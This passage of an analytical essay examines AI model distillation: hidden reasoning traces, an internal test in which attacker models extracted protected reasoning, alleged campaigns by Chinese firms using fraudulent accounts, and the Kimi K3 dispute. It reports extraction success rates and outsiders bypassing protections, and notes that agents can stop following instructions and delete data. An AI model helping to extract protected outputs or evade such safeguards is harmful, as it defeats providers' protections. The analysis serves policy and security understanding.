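A 99% cut in data could reduce what a rival learns by less than 99%. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign used to collect 10 billion reasoning tokens. At 5,400 tokens per example, the average in the data DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, a 90% cut would leave about 185,000 examples and a 99% cut about 18,500. Guha and colleagues usually needed only 31,600 examples to test whether a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to reason better, so the remaining data could still be useful.

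In an internal OpenAI test, six attacker models tried to extract protected reasoning. They saw only what an outside user would see and adjusted their approach based on the replies. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts to extract reasoning about earlier questions from GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and in 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

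The two versions differ in both the model and its protections, so the test can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't measure how much text real distillers obtained or what their models learned from it. At a rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 successes, although OpenAI would probably close many of the accounts first, since it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Human attackers may also find methods that the six models didn't try. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that outsiders had bypassed protections of this kind.

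### The cost to honest users

Customers also have good reasons to want the reasoning. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that they pay for those tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous system did. O'Shei admits that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may not notice until the agent has deleted something important.

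A summary reduces this problem but may leave out the detail that would have worried the customer. Rewritten traces could be worse, because the customer would seem to have the full reasoning but would be reading text that another model had deliberately changed.

The protections also affect developers who never look at the reasoning. On OpenAI's newest models, if a developer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, such as by shortening an old result to save money, the system discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI recommends leaving the history unchanged and shortening conversations with OpenAI's own tool.

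Anthropic likewise made some developers update their software. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, and since September 24, 2026 it has charged for blocked requests. OpenAI gave no such error rate in its November document. Anthropic also loses revenue because distillers are paying customers, and 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

### Combining these measures with a withheld teacher

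Withholding the teacher leaves the rival with a weaker model to learn from, and hiding the reasoning reduces how much it can learn from any model it queries. In the earlier example, the teacher scores 80, the student 70 and the rival 50 before training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival closes 60% of the gap between itself and the model it queries when it can read the reasoning, and 40% when it can't.

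| Best model the rival can query | Rival's score with visible reasoning | Rival's score with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68 | 62 |
| Student | 62 | 58 |

Withholding the teacher or hiding its reasoning alone cuts the rival's gain from 18 points to 12, and doing both cuts it to 8. Withholding the teacher lowers the gain by 6 points when the reasoning is visible but only 4 when it is hidden. A lab that trusts its protections therefore has less reason to withhold the teacher to prevent copying. If it doubts them, withholding is safer because the rival can't query the teacher to extract its reasoning.

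The lab can still train its own student on the teacher's full traces, so hiding them from outsiders doesn't make the released product worse.

Neither hidden reasoning nor altered outputs stop a rival from training on the student's final answers or using the student as a judge. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since November 20, 2026, forbid using its models to grade answers or select data for a competing model. But a company that already ignores the terms of use may ignore this rule too.

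If the lab publishes the student's weights, a rival can read every reasoning trace and turn off any altered sampling, so withholding the teacher is the only one of these measures that still works.

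## Have rivals caught up by copying released models?

In July 2026 the best Chinese model was probably about five months behind the best American models on sale, and further behind the ones American labs kept to themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse Chinese developers of narrowing the gap by training on text from American models without permission. They have published figures for how much text the developers collected, but nobody has published a measurement of how much that text improved the developers' models.

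### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | request data that led to particular researchers |
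| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Its best evidence of the campaigns' purpose concerns MiniMax. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

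The amount of text matters more than the number of exchanges. Lambert put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the average exchange was the same length at all three companies, MiniMax collected 118 to 314 billion tokens, Moonshot 31 to 82 billion, and DeepSeek only 1 to 4 billion. DeepSeek trained the smaller models distilled from R1 on 4.3 billion tokens, so MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty for supervised fine-tuning, provided the answers were good. DeepSeek's share looks more like an experiment, and Lambert thinks so too.

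In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates it from April 22 to June 5. According to CyberScoop, it involved 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million interactions, more than the other three companies' totals combined.

The US government went further on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named those four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the activity back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also argued that copying was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory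 names six Chinese AI firms*. A count of requests can't establish how much copying contributed to those models.

OpenAI was more cautious when, on September 30, it described a campaign against its own models. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Its published figures are also much smaller than Anthropic's. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when it shut the campaign down.

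Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its Commerce Ministry said on September 9 that the advisory had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and said that Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Neither the ministry nor the embassy addressed the specific figures. Moonshot's staff have replied in more detail, but only about one model, Kimi K3.

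### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest model whose weights anyone could download, and it did well enough in early tests to restart the debate about whether China had caught up. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

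*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that text from Fable 5 was used to train K3. The dates also cast doubt on the claim.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches Fable 5 off for all customers |
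| July 1 | Anthropic restores access worldwide |
| July 16 | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, as Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access later returned. Fable 5 was therefore available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's announcement. Leaving out the three days it was available in June, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days, calling it "Guinness World Record stuff". Shen (2026) quotes the joke in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, along with several researchers who called the accusation "political"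 or "reckless".

Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thought a few weeks was too little time to collect the data, train a model on it and release the result. This is clearly right for pretraining, since a new training run takes about three months by Epoch AI's rough estimate, but it is less clear for a late round of fine-tuning. If Moonshot had collected as much text from Fable 5 as DeepSeek used for the models it distilled from R1, the 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $215,000 at Fable's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. Training on that text three times would take less than a thousandth of the computing needed to pretrain the same model on 20 trillion tokens, or about an hour and a half on the same chips if pretraining took three months.

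So Moonshot could have added some text from Fable 5 at the last minute. But supervised fine-tuning normally comes before a long stretch of reinforcement learning, and the schedule left almost no time to repeat the reinforcement learning, test the model and prepare the launch. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 as a teacher probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models. Kratsios may have been right that Moonshot was collecting text from Fable 5 but wrong about which model benefited.

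Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, attributed K3's improvement to the company's own design changes. Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Huang also said that a new training method achieves with 20 trillion tokens what would otherwise take 40 trillion. According to the article, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who attacked Moonshot for publishing the weights, accepted that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance.

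Huang denied a rumour that K3 was a distilled replica of an existing model, but his reply doesn't rule out that Moonshot used text from Claude somewhere in its training. Earlier Claude models are a much more plausible source than Fable 5. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had held 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, almost five months before K3, and had concentrated on coding and tool use. K3 is strong in both, but Moonshot has said that it concentrates on professional work such as programming, so K3 might have been strong there anyway. Moonshot could also have used Opus 4.8, which was on sale for the last seven weeks before the launch, or learned from other Chinese companies' open models without breaking anyone's terms.

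The campaign OpenAI described came too late to matter much for K3. OpenAI saw only low-level activity in early July, and it peaked more than a week after K3 launched.

The case would be second-generation distillation if Fable 5 were itself a student. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) says Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, but gives no direct evidence. The long campaigns before June don't depend on this guess, because they targeted models that Anthropic was selling, and no one has established that a withheld teacher trained any of those models.

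### What is copying worth?

Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of copying as a saving in computing. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined, so Epoch AI asked whether copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

From a few loosely comparable cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving in compute across a broad range of abilities, short of the tenfold saving a rival would need. On GPQA-Diamond, models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. On the MATH test, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more, so the saving depends heavily on the subject. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch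 AI treats that as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, since the other methods must have helped.

The saving helps a rival catch up only if the leading lab doesn't get the same benefit. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the lab's computing, and copying makes that computing four times as effective. The lab's advantage falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold. But the lab can distill from its own best model, and if that makes its computing twice as effective, its advantage rises to fivefold. A lab that withholds its best model can therefore widen the gap by distilling from it, as well as by preventing the rival from copying it.

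CNAS considers copying a serious way around US limits on chip exports. Queries to an American model run on American chips, which leaves the rival's own chips free for other work. Fine-tuning on good answers also makes later reinforcement learning more productive. Once one Chinese company has published a model with the copied ability, others can train on that model, so a single copying campaign may spread an ability to several companies.

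CNAS's case that copying works on a large scale is mostly circumstantial. It cites remarks by Chinese researchers, including one who said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't copy models if it didn't help them. But copying is cheap enough that a company training frontier models might do it for quite a small improvement. The 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimates would cost between $4 million and $10 million, split among three companies, at Claude Opus 5's output price of $25 per million tokens.

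Lambert was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson when he argued that copying matters less as reinforcement learning grows. Thompson had argued that Chinese labs also distill during reinforcement learning, which would make copying more important. Lambert objects that model-written grades are a messy signal, and that a lab couldn't afford to use Fable for grading. Whether a lab could afford it depends on the scale. Having Fable 5 read ten million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $5 million at its launch price, not counting the cost of writing the grades. A company that can train a model of K3's size could perhaps afford that.

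Lambert and CNAS disagree less than they seem to, because Lambert's argument is about how much of the gain comes at each stage of training, while the policy question is what would have happened without the copied text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 30, fine-tuning on copied text raises it to 45, and reinforcement learning takes it to 75. Fine-tuning on the copied text directly produced a third of the gain. But if the model would have reached 55 without that text, copying was responsible for 20 of the 45 points gained, and if it would have reached 74, copying was responsible for only one. In the small experiments with R1's students, a teacher's text made the later reinforcement learning much more successful, which favors CNAS. However, those students started far behind R1, and a company like Moonshot now has strong models of its own to supply the first examples.

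CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect directly. Researchers would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the accused companies have. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming skill is easier to copy or that Chinese companies put more effort into it.

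### How far behind are the rivals?

In April 2026 Kratsios warned that copying lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). How closely they match depends heavily on the test. In July, for example, K3 was at or near the top in designing web pages and writing efficient code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

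scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, estimated K3's lag with two broad indexes. The first, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 58% of its weight to office-style tasks for AI agents and fairly short coding problems. The second is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, the model for Anthropic's AECI. It assumes that a model's score on each test depends on the model's ability and on two properties of the test:

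expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise above that point. Fitting all models and tests together gives each model one ability score without choosing weights by hand.

| Index | K3's lag behind similar US models | Lag between the overall trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
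| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The ECI figures are more useful for judging general ability, but they depend on a preliminary score for K3 of about 155.5, with a 90% range of roughly 154 to 158. They are also from July, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. A newer Chinese model could have a longer or shorter lag.

All four figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. Another way to measure the gap is to project when Chinese developers will match a particular American model. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on April 7. On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months later. On its own faster trend, Moonshot would reach it around December 23, 2026, after about 8.6 months.

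The two kinds of lag can differ a lot, because the leader and the follower improve at different speeds. Moonshot's K3 was about 5.5 ECI points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been gaining about 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so that gap equals 2.6 months of Anthropic's progress or 4.8 months of Moonshot's.

### What does withholding add?

A rival's distance from a withheld model also includes the gap between that model and the best one on sale. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from February 24, according to scaling01, who warns that it may not have been the exact version Anthropic later described. The public got about the same ability three and a half months later, on June 9, with Fable 5. Kaplan's charts suggest that the gap persisted. When he published them on December 4, Anthropic still wasn't selling anything as strong as its internal model from September,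 so its customers were at least two months behind its staff.

Adding two to three and a half months to K3's lag on the ECI puts the best Chinese model roughly six to ten months behind the best American model in private use. The sum is rough because K3's lag is measured against public models, mainly OpenAI's, in July, while the added months are how far Anthropic's products trailed its internal models at other times of the year. OpenAI's delay may be longer or shorter. Moonshot presumably also had K3 for some time before announcing it, so a fair comparison of the companies' in-house models would subtract that period.

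When a lab stops releasing its best models, the public frontier also stops advancing, so rivals appear to catch up even though withholding hasn't changed what they can do. scaling01 thinks this explains much of K3's apparent success, because American labs were holding back stronger models while the legal rules for releasing them were unclear.

The following invented example shows why adding the lags can't reveal what withholding does. In each case the lab finishes a model in January.

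| What happens | Lab releases the model | Rival matches it | Rival's lag behind the release | Rival's lag behind the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab withholds the model for three months | April | October | 6 months | 9 months |
| Lab releases it at once, and copying doesn't help | January | October | 9 months | 9 months |
| Lab releases it at once, and copying helps | January | August | 7 months | 7 months |

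If copying would have helped, withholding delayed the rival by two months. Otherwise, it made the rival look three months closer to the public frontier without slowing it down. An outsider sees only the first row and can't tell which of the others would have happened instead. The rival's lag also depends on its chips, staff, data and research, which would leave it behind even if it could query every model.

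Fable 5's release offers a weak natural experiment. Before June 9 rivals couldn't query a Claude model of that strength, and since July 1 they have been able to, at least through other people's accounts. If copying from the strongest model matters a lot, Chinese models whose fine-tuning began after July should improve faster than the earlier trend. But Anthropic has strengthened its protections since then, and Chinese companies may have obtained more chips or found better methods, so even a clear change would have several possible explanations.

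A withheld model could also increase its owner's lead by speeding up research. If it made a lab's research 25% faster for six months, the lab would gain a month and a half of progress. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected them to grow within a few years and to widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

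The lab would get this speed-up whether or not it sold the model. Withholding the model adds to the lab's lead only by denying rivals' researchers the same help, and they already get some help from their own models. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the efficient chip code that AI researchers need for their experiments.
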